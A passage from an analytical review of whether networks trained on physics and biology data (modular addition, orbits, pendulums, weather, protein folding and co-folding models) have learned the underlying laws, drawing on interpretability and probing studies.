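which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. The whole number k sets how fast the angle grows, and the clock face has k = 1. A single value of k gives near-ties. For 110 + 5 with k = 1, the right answer, 2, scores 1, but 3 scores 0.998. With k = 40, 3 scores only −0.61, but now 67 scores 0.998. Since 67 scores −0.89 with k = 1, adding the two scores separates 2 from both of them. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks in the original analysis used between three and eight values of k.

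If this account is right, removing the waves with the network's own values of k should ruin its answers, while removing other waves should do little harm. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm with experiments of this kind and by analysing the network's parameters and activity. They also explained why the network suddenly gets the held-out pairs right. The circuit grows gradually during training, and the network later loses the parts that had memorized examples. These changes can't be seen from the accuracy alone. For a simpler network, Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives formulas for parameters that solve the task.

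Later studies found that the details vary between networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led to different circuits. One type of network used all 56 possible values of k for 113, while another used far fewer. The paper argues that the different circuits all carry out the same abstract algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of k to the random starting parameters. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that removing waves shows that the circuit matters, but not why training produces it.

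*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on data with so many wrong labels that the networks' accuracy was only 0.40%. The researchers extracted the phase of each unit's wave, meaning where on the circle the wave peaks, and built cleaned-up networks with the same phases. These had an accuracy of 95.8%, so the original networks' parameters contained a rough version of the right algorithm. Someone who looks for a law inside a network could therefore find a correct one that the network's predictions don't follow.

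A network that only adds is also easier to analyse than a large language model. In *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, Kvinge, Coda and colleagues looked for mathematical structure in language models. They found that the models stored a lot of information about numbers, such as their divisibility, but that the representations tended to be local and not very robust.

### Sparse autoencoders and a model of fluids

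Probes need a quantity to look for, and researchers studying a network trained on turbulent fluids may not know which quantities it uses. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a layer's activity into many features, few of them active at once. It turns the layer's list of numbers h into a much longer list of features f, and then tries to rebuild h:

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

h ≈ Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and W, V, b and c are parameters. Training makes the rebuilt list as close as possible to the original, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most features at zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one thing, even where the network's own units respond to several. They still have to find out what that thing is, usually by looking at the inputs that activate the feature.

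In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) applied this method to Walrus, a foundation model built by the research group Polymathic to predict the motion of fluids and other continuous media. They obtained more than 20,000 features from a single layer of the model. They chose which features to examine using enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid is swirling (the square of its local spin, added up over the whole flow). They focused on shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other at different speeds, and compared simulations with different settings.

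Some groups of features played similar roles across settings, but only intermittently, and they did not match the components into which physicists usually divide such flows. Walrus's predictions also differed systematically from the simulations. Structures in the flow were sometimes too spread out and sometimes too concentrated, and the researchers connected some of these errors to changes in which features were active.

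Walrus may have a patchwork of procedures, as Freeborn would expect, but this result does not rule out that it contains fluid mechanics. Its physics could be spread over several layers, while the study looked at only one, or the sparse autoencoder could have divided it up unhelpfully. The study also selected features by enstrophy, so it may have missed those that have little to do with swirling. MacMillan and Ouellette did find interpretable physical features in the weather network GraphCast, so the difficulty of finding them in Walrus is not general to networks trained on fluids.

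A sparse autoencoder can also leave out some of what a network uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from replacing one layer's activity in a language model with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. With the best tools of the time, the model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The features evidently missed much of what the model used.

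In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay the company Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata doubts that researchers need to untangle networks at all. The usual argument for sparse autoencoders is that a network with too few units uses the same unit for unrelated concepts, as in the famous example of a unit that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now attributes such units to flaws in the architecture of the early image network where researchers studied them. Researchers had found almost no interpretable units in that network's last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the units there were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the evidence comes from image and language models, so it may not carry over to a model like Walrus.

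### How complete an account to expect

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, by breaking the model into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account had proven difficult and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety within 18 months. This work is urgent partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems directly.

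Anthropic's team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text, such as the one in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The company uses such tools in monitors for its models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Both teams changed direction largely because of what safety work needs, so their decisions don't show that a complete account is impossible. A monitor can be useful if it detects a few kinds of bad behaviour in time, even if nobody knows how the rest of the model works. A biologist who wants a theory of protein folding from a network needs to know the steps between input and output. Still, if specialists with full access to their own models found such steps hard to recover, scientists shouldn't count on present methods to extract a whole theory from a large network.

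### From the network to its domain

Even a complete account of a network would face Kieval's objection that explaining the network is not the same as explaining its domain. For Othello and addition, the difference hardly matters, because people already know the rules and can compare them with what they find in the network. They can't make a full comparison for a living cell, because nobody has a complete set of rules for one.

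Bao's pendulum study partly closes the gap. Bao trained three copies of DreamerV3 on simulated video of a frictionless pendulum and three on video of a damped one. Without friction, energy stays constant during a swing. With damping, every swing dies away to the same resting position, so any quantity that stayed constant during each swing would have to be the same for all swings. In all three frictionless copies, the search found a nearly constant quantity that correlated with energy at 0.967 to 0.975. In the damped copies, it found nothing comparable, and the correlations were below 0.1. The result depended on the physics in the training data and was not just a product of the search.

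Bao then used the quantity to correct the network. When DreamerV3 predicts many frames ahead without seeing new ones, the quantity drifts, as if the pendulum were gaining or losing energy. Bao adjusted the network's activity at each step to push the quantity back towards its starting value. Over 50 frames, this reduced the prediction error by about 3% in each copy, whereas doing the same with random polynomials typically raised it by 54%. Bao's edits brought the predictions closer to how the pendulum really moved, whereas the Othello edits made the predictions fit a board the researchers had made up. Bao's edits are therefore evidence about pendulums as well as about the network. However, the improvement was small, and in one of the three copies several random polynomials worked better. Bao also needed the textbook formula to recognize the quantity as energy.

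If a quantity is in no textbook, researchers would need a way to measure it without the network, since otherwise no observation could contradict a claim about it. They would also have to state how it relates to other measurable quantities and test that relation in a case where a rival account predicts something different. For example, two laws that give the same circular orbit can be distinguished by releasing a body from rest. Finding the quantity in networks with different architectures and training data would help, but an experiment on the domain would be more convincing. Suppose turning down a feature in a model of cells lowers the growth it predicts, and the feature seems to track a particular protein. Biologists could then reduce that protein in real cells and see whether they grow more slowly. If they do, the experiment supports the claim about the protein independently of the network.

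## Have models trained on physics learned its laws?

Planetary orbits are a good test of whether a network has learned a physical law, because researchers already know the law and can simulate as many orbits as they need. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 billion tokens of simulated orbits, and found no sign that it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. Two later papers attribute this result to the way Vafa and colleagues encoded the orbits and the way they tested the network.

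The network predicts well on solar systems outside its training data, with an R² above 0.9999. A planet often moves only a little between readings, so repeating its last position also gives a small error, but the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues wanted to know what the network learns easily. Their inductive bias probe fine-tunes copies of the network on many small, invented tasks and compares the copies' outputs on new inputs. Despite its name, the probe does not read the network's internal activity.

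The simplest example in their paper is a "lattice", a line of up to five positions. An input is a list of moves (left, right or stay) starting from position 1, and the state is the position where the moves end. The lists "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled lists, and use it to label other lists. They do this 100 times with different labels. Two measures summarize the answers:

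respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

The researchers rescale both measures so that a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative model scores 0. Both measures are necessary, since a network that gave every list the label 0 would respect state perfectly without distinguishing anything.

The same test works for Othello, where the state is the board position. The table gives some of the results. The LSTM and Mamba-2 designs read a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary of it.

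| Network | Lattice: respecting | Lattice: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The three trained networks chose legal moves more than 99% of the time in both domains, so their probe scores are low for networks that predict so well. On Othello, the trained transformer scored no better than one that had never seen a game. But when the researchers trained both transformers to tell which colour had more discs on the board, the one with earlier training was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%, so the first had learned something useful about boards from the games. The probe is stricter, partly because it uses lists that contain the same opening moves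 in different orders, which lead to very similar boards.

The networks tended to confuse boards that have the same legal moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing state was 0.46 on pairs of such boards and 0.63 on other pairs. This makes sense, because a network trained to predict the next move needs to identify the legal moves, and it can often do that with some of the discs wrong. The editing experiments on Othello networks showed that a network can encode the board and use it to choose moves. Apparently it can do that and still not rely on the board when it learns something new.

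### Force predictions that fit no law

For orbits, the researchers used invented tasks whose answers depended on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict a real physical quantity, the force on each planet. It received the correct force at 1% of the points on the solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger experiment, the researchers fine-tuned it on 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples of predictions and got five different formulas, including

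F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

According to the first of these formulas, the force doesn't depend on distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. If its predictions follow no short formula, the search will still return one, and small differences between samples can change which one it returns. The result is therefore better evidence that the network had no simple law of force than that it had five.

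As a control, the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses and distances, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times. That rules out a fault in the search. But the control was easier than the network's task, because the network had to infer the masses from the positions. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so its path around a much heavier star reveals almost nothing about that mass. The researchers partly made up for this by including two correct forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move and their paths do reveal the masses. The formula was still wrong:

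F ∝ m₁ / eʳ

So missing information about the masses can't be the whole explanation.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, with no indication that the ten values were forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the other times were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have recovered many unfamiliar laws when they could choose their own experiments.

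### Blurred coordinates and context length

*From Kepler to Newton* traces part of the failure to the 7,000 bins into which Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate. A transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers, which are random at first. Before training, the lists for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for bins on opposite sides of the solar system, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. In the original network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network can't calculate distances accurately from positions this imprecise, let alone forces. But the network's predictions were so accurate that it probably had finer information about positions in some form the probe missed.

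Experiments on simple waves showed how much data it takes to learn the map:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

The researchers avoided the problem by giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well, because small errors build up when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions. Simulated planets fell into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. It then predicted better than the version with bins at every amount of data tested.

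Even so, the network did not calculate forces unless its context length, the number of past positions it received, was short. With a context of 100, linear probes recovered the shape and direction of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With a context of two, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. The researchers call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

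Some algebra shows why two positions lead to forces. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line at constant speed. Suppose a planet circles at radius 1 and speed 1, with Δt = 0.2. Its current position is (1, 0) and its previous one was (0.980, −0.199), so a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). It actually reaches (0.980, 0.199). Dividing the difference in x, −0.040, by Δt² gives about −1, the correct acceleration. Any network that predicts well from two positions therefore has to calculate something equivalent to the acceleration, so it's not surprising that a probe can find it.

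This network also captured only part of Newton's law. Every simulated planet orbited a star of the same mass, so the network could learn how the pull weakens with distance but not how it depends on mass. The two networks also differ only in degree, since a probe could recover a fair amount of both descriptions from each.

The Keplerian network predicted better. In the example above, an error of 0.01 in the current position changes the calculated acceleration by 0.5, half its true value, whereas fitting an ellipse to 100 points averages such errors out. The researchers got a network to use forces only by withholding the information it needed for the more accurate method. Training a network to predict orbits accurately may therefore favour Kepler's description over Newton's.

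### Does fine-tuning destroy the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that testing a network by fine-tuning it may destroy the knowledge that researchers are trying to measure, because fine-tuning changes the network's parameters. They trained a transformer on orbits, as Vafa and colleagues had done, and compared several ways of extracting forces from it on 50 sets of orbits unlike the training data.

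| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The unchanged network clearly contained information about forces in a simpler form than the raw positions did. After fine-tuning, its units tracked the planet's speed and distance less closely, though they still tracked mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. That explanation is odd, because distance matters more than anything else when the star's mass is always the same. It also doesn't apply to the experiment that produced the five strange formulas, because the stars in its 9,000 systems had many different masses.

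Their experiments on fluids suggest that fine-tuning can mislead in either direction. It did little harm for a turbulent layer of gas. The correlation with the gas's internal energy was 0.81 after fine-tuning, while a linear probe with the same weights at every time step reached 0.83 on the best unchanged network. For a simulated supernova, which none of the networks predicted well, the same kind of probe reached only about 0.2 at best. Fine-tuning reached 0.71, so the network apparently learned something new during it. The linear probe also has weaknesses. In the turbulent gas, it led to the formula E ≈ 1.48P, close to the true 1.5P, but the pressure P was one of the network's inputs, so the probe could have found the energy in any activity that preserved the pressure.

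A correlation of 0.91 is also too low to identify a law of force. If distances are spread evenly between 1 and 3, a force that falls as 1/r has a correlation of 0.99 with one that falls as 1/r². The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from their probe contains a 1/r² term, but adds it to a messy remainder, whereas Newton's law multiplies it by the masses.

So the two groups' results are compatible. The network has usable information about forces, but ordinary fine-tuning fails to turn it into correct predictions. That failure matters to anyone who plans to adapt such a network to new tasks, whatever its cause, but it doesn't prove that the information was missing. Researchers could leave the network unchanged, train a linear probe on only a handful of forces, and test it on stars much heavier than those in the training data. They could also edit the activity that encodes the force,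 as others did with the Othello board, and check whether the planet's predicted path bends accordingly.

### Supplying some of the physics

Other researchers have asked how much physics they need to supply to a model. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and the long context but also trained the transformer to predict each planet's angular momentum, a measure of its motion around the star that stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this reduced the average squared error of the predicted positions from 0.86 to 0.14, in units of the Earth-Sun distance squared. It's less clear that the physics was responsible. A similar task using a quantity that changes along the orbit gave a much worse average error, 2.02, but predicting angular momentum gave a lower error in only three of the five runs.

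Models that predicted orbits better still did not learn the law of force. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned nine versions of their network on 25 forces per orbit and scored the force directions the versions predicted, where 1 is a perfect match. The ordinary version scored 0.34 and the best one 0.54. When they doubled the star's mass without further training, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41. Gravity always pulls a planet straight towards its star, but even the best version was far from having learned this.

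The same paper describes networks that predict a pendulum's motion from two images. One version calculates accelerations from a learned energy and uses them to predict the motion step by step. Its typical error over 20 seconds was 0.22 radians, compared with 0.88 for a version that predicts image features. Most of the improvement came from calculating accelerations, since a version that learned them without a learned energy reached 0.25. The learned energy had a larger effect on the drift in the pendulum's energy, which it reduced about 40-fold.

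Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, explain when a learned model can answer questions about changed laws, such as how a fluid would move under stronger gravity. They trained small networks on charged particles and on shallow water. The networks had to derive motion from a learned energy, friction could only remove energy, and a parameter θ, such as the strength of gravity, had to enter the equations as

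rate of change = θ × g(state) + h(state)

The network learns the functions g and h. If it gets them right, it can predict the motion for a value of θ that never occurred in training. Networks of the same size without this structure did no better than chance at such predictions. The structured networks also failed when Wang and colleagues changed a parameter whose role in the equations they had not specified.

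More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the values of θ in the training data do not determine the law on their own. Under Newton's law, a planet's acceleration is the star's mass times a function of distance. Someone who assumes that form can work out how a planet would accelerate around a star twice as heavy, but training data from stars of one mass provide no evidence for that form over others.

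### Swinging lamps on video

Video models are an interesting comparison because their designers usually give them no equations. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six image-to-video models on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling. The shaking came from models of buildings subjected to recorded earthquakes. The video models were trained only to reproduce the videos. Before fine-tuning, none of them could produce a normal swing.

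The researchers then tested three consequences of the pendulum equation. The lamp should swing most when the shaking is close to the lamp's natural frequency, and all six models reproduced this to within about 6%. Because the lamp hangs from a rigid rod, it should rise by the right amount at both ends of its swing, and five models passed this test. Finally, the period should be about 7% longer for a swing of 60 degrees than for one of 10 degrees. Five models reproduced this when given two seconds of earlier video.

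The last result is impressive because the training videos contained little evidence of the effect. It accounted for 0.74% of the squared movement, and only 1% of the two-second clips showed swings beyond 45 degrees. Li and colleagues also checked that the models weren't copying the period from the earlier video. They replaced that video with one of a swing whose period did not depend on its size, and the models mostly still made large swings slower. The models estimated each lamp's natural period from the picture, even when they were given a wrong length, and four of them did so for rods longer or shorter than any in training.

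Starting from a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, a model called Wan usually made the lamp swing with the right period. Another model, Hunyuan, left the lamp motionless, although it had passed all three tests when given two seconds of earlier video. A single picture doesn't show whether the lamp is moving, and Hunyuan apparently couldn't infer the right starting state from an unfamiliar position. Someone who saw only the motionless lamp would wrongly conclude that Hunyuan had not learned how pendulums behave.

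Accuracy was a poor guide here too. Two networks that the researchers trained from scratch on the same videos had about half of Wan's error on similar cases. But when the scene contained three lamps, these networks merged them into one, whereas all six larger models kept them separate. In a further experiment, Wan also learned to predict a block that rocks and hits the floor, but in its predictions the block lost only about 31% as much speed on impact as it should have.

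These tests measure behaviour, so they do not show how the models calculate the motion. They also compare the videos with the equation that generated the training data. Wan animated a photograph of a real lamp so that it swung in time with that equation, but the researchers did not compare the result with a film of the lamp swinging.

### Weather models outside their training data

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather, which meteorologists have reconstructed from observations. They now match or beat the best physics-based models on many measures of accuracy. Researchers can test whether these models have learned physics by changing the starting conditions and seeing how the forecast responds.

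In the real atmosphere, very small disturbances should grow extremely fast, because errors at the scale of a single cloud soon spread to larger scales. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Physics-based models reproduce it, but *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that small disturbances in standard AI models grew at the same modest rate whatever their size.

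The same paper also describes a network trained to predict yesterday's weather from today's. Its predictions remained useful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for an ordinary forecast. Predicting that far back should be practically impossible. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences as time passes, so running the equations backwards magnifies tiny errors until the calculation breaks down.

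Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on the Lorenz 96 system, a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on widely spaced readings of the slow variables behaved like the AI weather models. In networks trained on the full data, small disturbances grew rapidly and the past could not be predicted, both as physics requires, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. A similar trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances one hour at a time responded to small disturbances more like a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. It also takes 24 steps for each one the other takes, which gives its errors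 more chances to build up.

As with orbits, the model that predicted better behaved less like the physics. The researchers think AI models learn the average effect of small processes on large ones without reproducing the rapid growth of errors. This helps in forecasting next week's weather, but it may be a serious fault in a model meant to show how the climate would respond to new conditions.

Larger disturbances give mixed results. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) corrected a single variable, such as temperature, partway through a 60-day forecast and checked whether the other variables improved, as they would in a physically consistent model. Two of the four models spread the correction sensibly, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed this mostly fails. The paper presents this as confirming a 1969 prediction, but that conclusion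 assumes the models respond as the atmosphere does, which the experiment was meant to test.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) compared AI climate models with the sea surface warmed by 2 and 4 degrees, well outside their training data. The land should warm more than the sea. Some models, including NeuralGCM and DLESyM, came fairly close to a physics-based model on this, while two versions of ArchesWeather did not reproduce the extra warming over land. NeuralGCM combines learned parts with physical equations, so its success is weaker evidence of what a network can learn by itself.

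Storms stronger than any in the training data test whether a model can extrapolate, and AI weather models have done poorly on them so far. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list unprecedented extremes among the known failures of these models, citing work by Sun and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues found in April 2026 that physics-based models were better than AI models at forecasting record-breaking extremes. A partial exception is that AI models can sometimes forecast an event that is new to one region because they have learned from similar events elsewhere. This is useful, but it doesn't require them to extrapolate beyond their training data as a whole.

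The newest models do better on strong storms in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. Google DeepMind's FGN predicted the storms' locations better than the leading European physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms compared from 2025. But FGN and GenCast, another of the three, underestimated the strongest winds. Some of this error probably comes from the reconstructed weather data used in training, in which cyclones are too weak.

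FGN also reproduced the relation between wind and pressure in cyclones, where lower pressure at the centre goes with stronger wind. The rank correlation was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts and −0.88 in the weather analyses used for comparison, although FGN's training scored each variable separately. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that FGN has learned the mechanism. They also didn't select storms stronger than those in the training data, so the relation could still fail for a record-breaking one.

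Researchers can also simulate extreme storms. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used a weather model to search for small changes in the conditions before Hurricane Fiona of 2022 that would make the storm more destructive. They found changes that sent it along a path like Hurricane Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. No such storm has happened, so there are no observations to compare it with. Running a separate physics-based model from the same altered conditions would at least show whether known physics allows such a storm.

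## What have protein, genome and cell models learned about biology?

Researchers can compare a network that models a pendulum or a planet with an equation they already trust. Biologists have few such equations, so they first have to decide what a model would need to do to count as a theory. A theory of protein folding should explain why a protein takes its shape, even if the protein is unlike any in nature. A theory of the genome should let people work out what a stretch of DNA does. A theory of the cell should predict how switching off one gene changes the activity of the others.

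### How related sequences reveal a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of links called residues, each of which is one of 20 kinds of amino acid. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of residues. The model relies heavily on related sequences, mostly from other species, which a search program finds and lines up beforehand.

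Suppose residue 20 has a positive charge and touches residue 75, which has a negative one. If a mutation makes residue 20 negative, the two repel each other and the protein may become unstable. A second mutation that makes residue 75 positive then helps the organism survive. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together. Anyone who compares thousands of related sequences can infer from this pattern that the two residues touch, without knowing anything about charge. Enough of these contacts nearly determine the protein's shape.

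AlphaFold is considerably less accurate without the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins. A protein in a cell folds without those sequences, so AlphaFold's reliance on them suggests that it depends more on the results of evolution than on the physics of folding.

### An energy function of a kind

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argue that AlphaFold has also learned some of the physics. Proteins tend to settle into the shape with the lowest free energy, so predicting that shape from physics requires a way to score shapes and a way to search through an enormous number of them. Roney and Ovchinnikov suggest that AlphaFold has learned to score shapes and needs the related sequences only to search.

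To test this, they gave AlphaFold a sequence without its relatives, together with a candidate shape, or "decoy". They ranked thousands of decoys for each of 133 proteins by combining the network's confidence with how closely its output matched the decoy. The average rank correlation with the decoys' true quality was 0.925. A network designed for this job reached 0.831, and the energy function of Rosetta, a program whose scoring rules people wrote by hand, reached 0.760. AlphaFold also did better than the specialized methods on proteins from a later competition. Yet when it had neither relatives nor a decoy, its predicted shapes were poor, averaging 0.408 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

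This is good evidence that AlphaFold can judge how well a sequence fits a shape. But Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" to mean only a score that is best near the natural shape, not the physical quantity. Based on AlphaFold's predictions of which proteins bind to one called LC8, *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) similarly concludes that the learned energy function probably resembles the natural one only near its lowest points.

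That limits what AlphaFold can explain. A folding chain passes through many shapes far from the final one, and their energies determine how fast it folds, which part forms first and where it can get stuck. A network could predict every final shape correctly and still give no information about any of this.

### Charge inside the folding networks

Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, looked for physics inside ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold (a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2). They studied two simple shapes, the helix and the hairpin, in which two strands lie side by side. They copied the network's internal activity for a hairpin in one protein into a part of another protein that normally forms a helix, or the reverse. In about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts, the predicted shape changed to match the copied activity.

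They then found a direction in the activity that separates positive from negative residues. When they pushed two neighbouring helices towards opposite charges, all three networks predicted hairpins in some cases. In ESMFold, pushing both strands of a hairpin towards the same charge moved them about 10 ångströms apart. The effects came mainly from the early layers. In later layers, a linear probe predicted the distances between residues with an R² of about 0.9.

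So the networks use charge in the direction that physics predicts. However, opposite charges often face each other in natural hairpins, so a network could learn that pattern without learning that opposite charges attract in general. The general law would also apply elsewhere, such as to a drug molecule next to a protein.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Co-folding models predict the joint shape of a protein and a small molecule, or ligand, that attaches to it. When given the binding site, AlphaFold 3 places the ligand correctly in over 93% of cases on a standard benchmark, compared with about 60% for a traditional physics-based program. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on deliberately ruined binding sites.

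Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They replaced the 11 residues that touch ATP, first with tiny glycine, then with bulky phenylalanine, which fills the pocket, and finally with residues very different from the originals in size and polarity. In a separate test, they changed ATP's negatively charged tail to a positive one. They also used physics-based simulations to estimate how often the ligand would stay bound.

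| Change | Probability of binding in simulation | Predictions of the four networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | All place ATP in the pocket |
| Residues replaced with glycine | 0.42 | All keep ATP in the same position |
| Residues replaced with phenylalanine | 0.00 | Two keep ATP fully in the pocket, and the others stay biased towards it |
| Residues replaced with dissimilar ones | 0.00 | All keep ATP in the original site |
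| ATP given a charge of +1 | 0.00 | Little change in any |

Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The results were similar for a second protein, MEK1, which was not in the networks' training data, although RoseTTAFold never placed its ligand correctly. Masters and colleagues then altered the binding sites of 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold 3 had placed the ligand correctly in 78% before the changes and still put it in the same place in 42–52% afterwards.

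The glycine test is the weakest, since the simulations show ATP would often still bind. The simulations are also approximate, and nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory. Even so, a pocket full of phenylalanine has no room for ATP, and the networks should have detected that. They probably failed to because a search for related sequences returns the same relatives for the altered protein as for the original, so the networks receive nearly the same information.

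The networks were somewhat sensitive to chemistry. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 partly moved the ligand out once its charge reached +3. When Masters and colleagues attached methyl groups to glucose, which weakens its binding to an enzyme, AlphaFold 3 moved it away gradually. Chai-1 ejected it after the first methyl group, which the researchers treat as the expected response. But in their simulation, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time, so Chai-1 seems to have overestimated the effect.

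Newer models may do better. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT releases breakthrough protein-binding affinity model*, Boltz-2 learned partly from simulations of moving molecules and can use physical cues to make its structures more realistic. That should reduce overlaps between atoms, but a ligand can be in the wrong place without overlapping anything. Biohub (2026), a biomedical research organization, used its model ESMFold2 to design small proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. In the laboratory, 36–88% of these small proteins bound, and they had little similarity to known sequences. This is strong evidence that the model can predict new interactions. It's a different test from ruining a binding pocket, though, because designers can choose the cases where the model is most confident, while Masters and colleagues chose cases where resemblance to known proteins is misleading.

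### Physics or a library of fragments?

Protein language models learn from sequences alone, by training to predict hidden amino acids. ESMFold uses one such model, ESM-2, to predict a protein's structure from a single sequence, so some people wondered whether ESM-2 had learned the physics of folding. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, concluded that it had not.

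ESM-2 does better on proteins with more relatives in its training data, although the same physics applies to all proteins. ESMFold, which uses ESM-2 to predict structures, also seems to make errors on isoforms, the variants that cells make by leaving out part of a gene's message. One isoform of human myoglobin lacks two helices, which exposes a patch of residues normally shielded from water. The remaining chain probably can't keep its usual shape, but ESMFold predicted a structure within 0.81 ångströms of that shape. AlphaFold 2 made the same apparent error, and both models made similar ones on many of the 18 isoforms tested. However, nobody has measured the isoforms' real shapes.

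The researchers then asked whether ESM-2 recognizes whole protein families or only short fragments that tend to touch. They hid everything except two segments of 11 residues that touch in the full protein, then gradually uncovered more. Uncovering the residues next to the segments restored the predicted contact about three times as effectively as uncovering random ones. In one starch-binding protein, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices when 13 extra residues were visible on each side, but predicted the complete contact when 14 were. Jumps like this were common. They make sense if the network has to recognize a stored fragment, but forces between atoms would not appear so suddenly.

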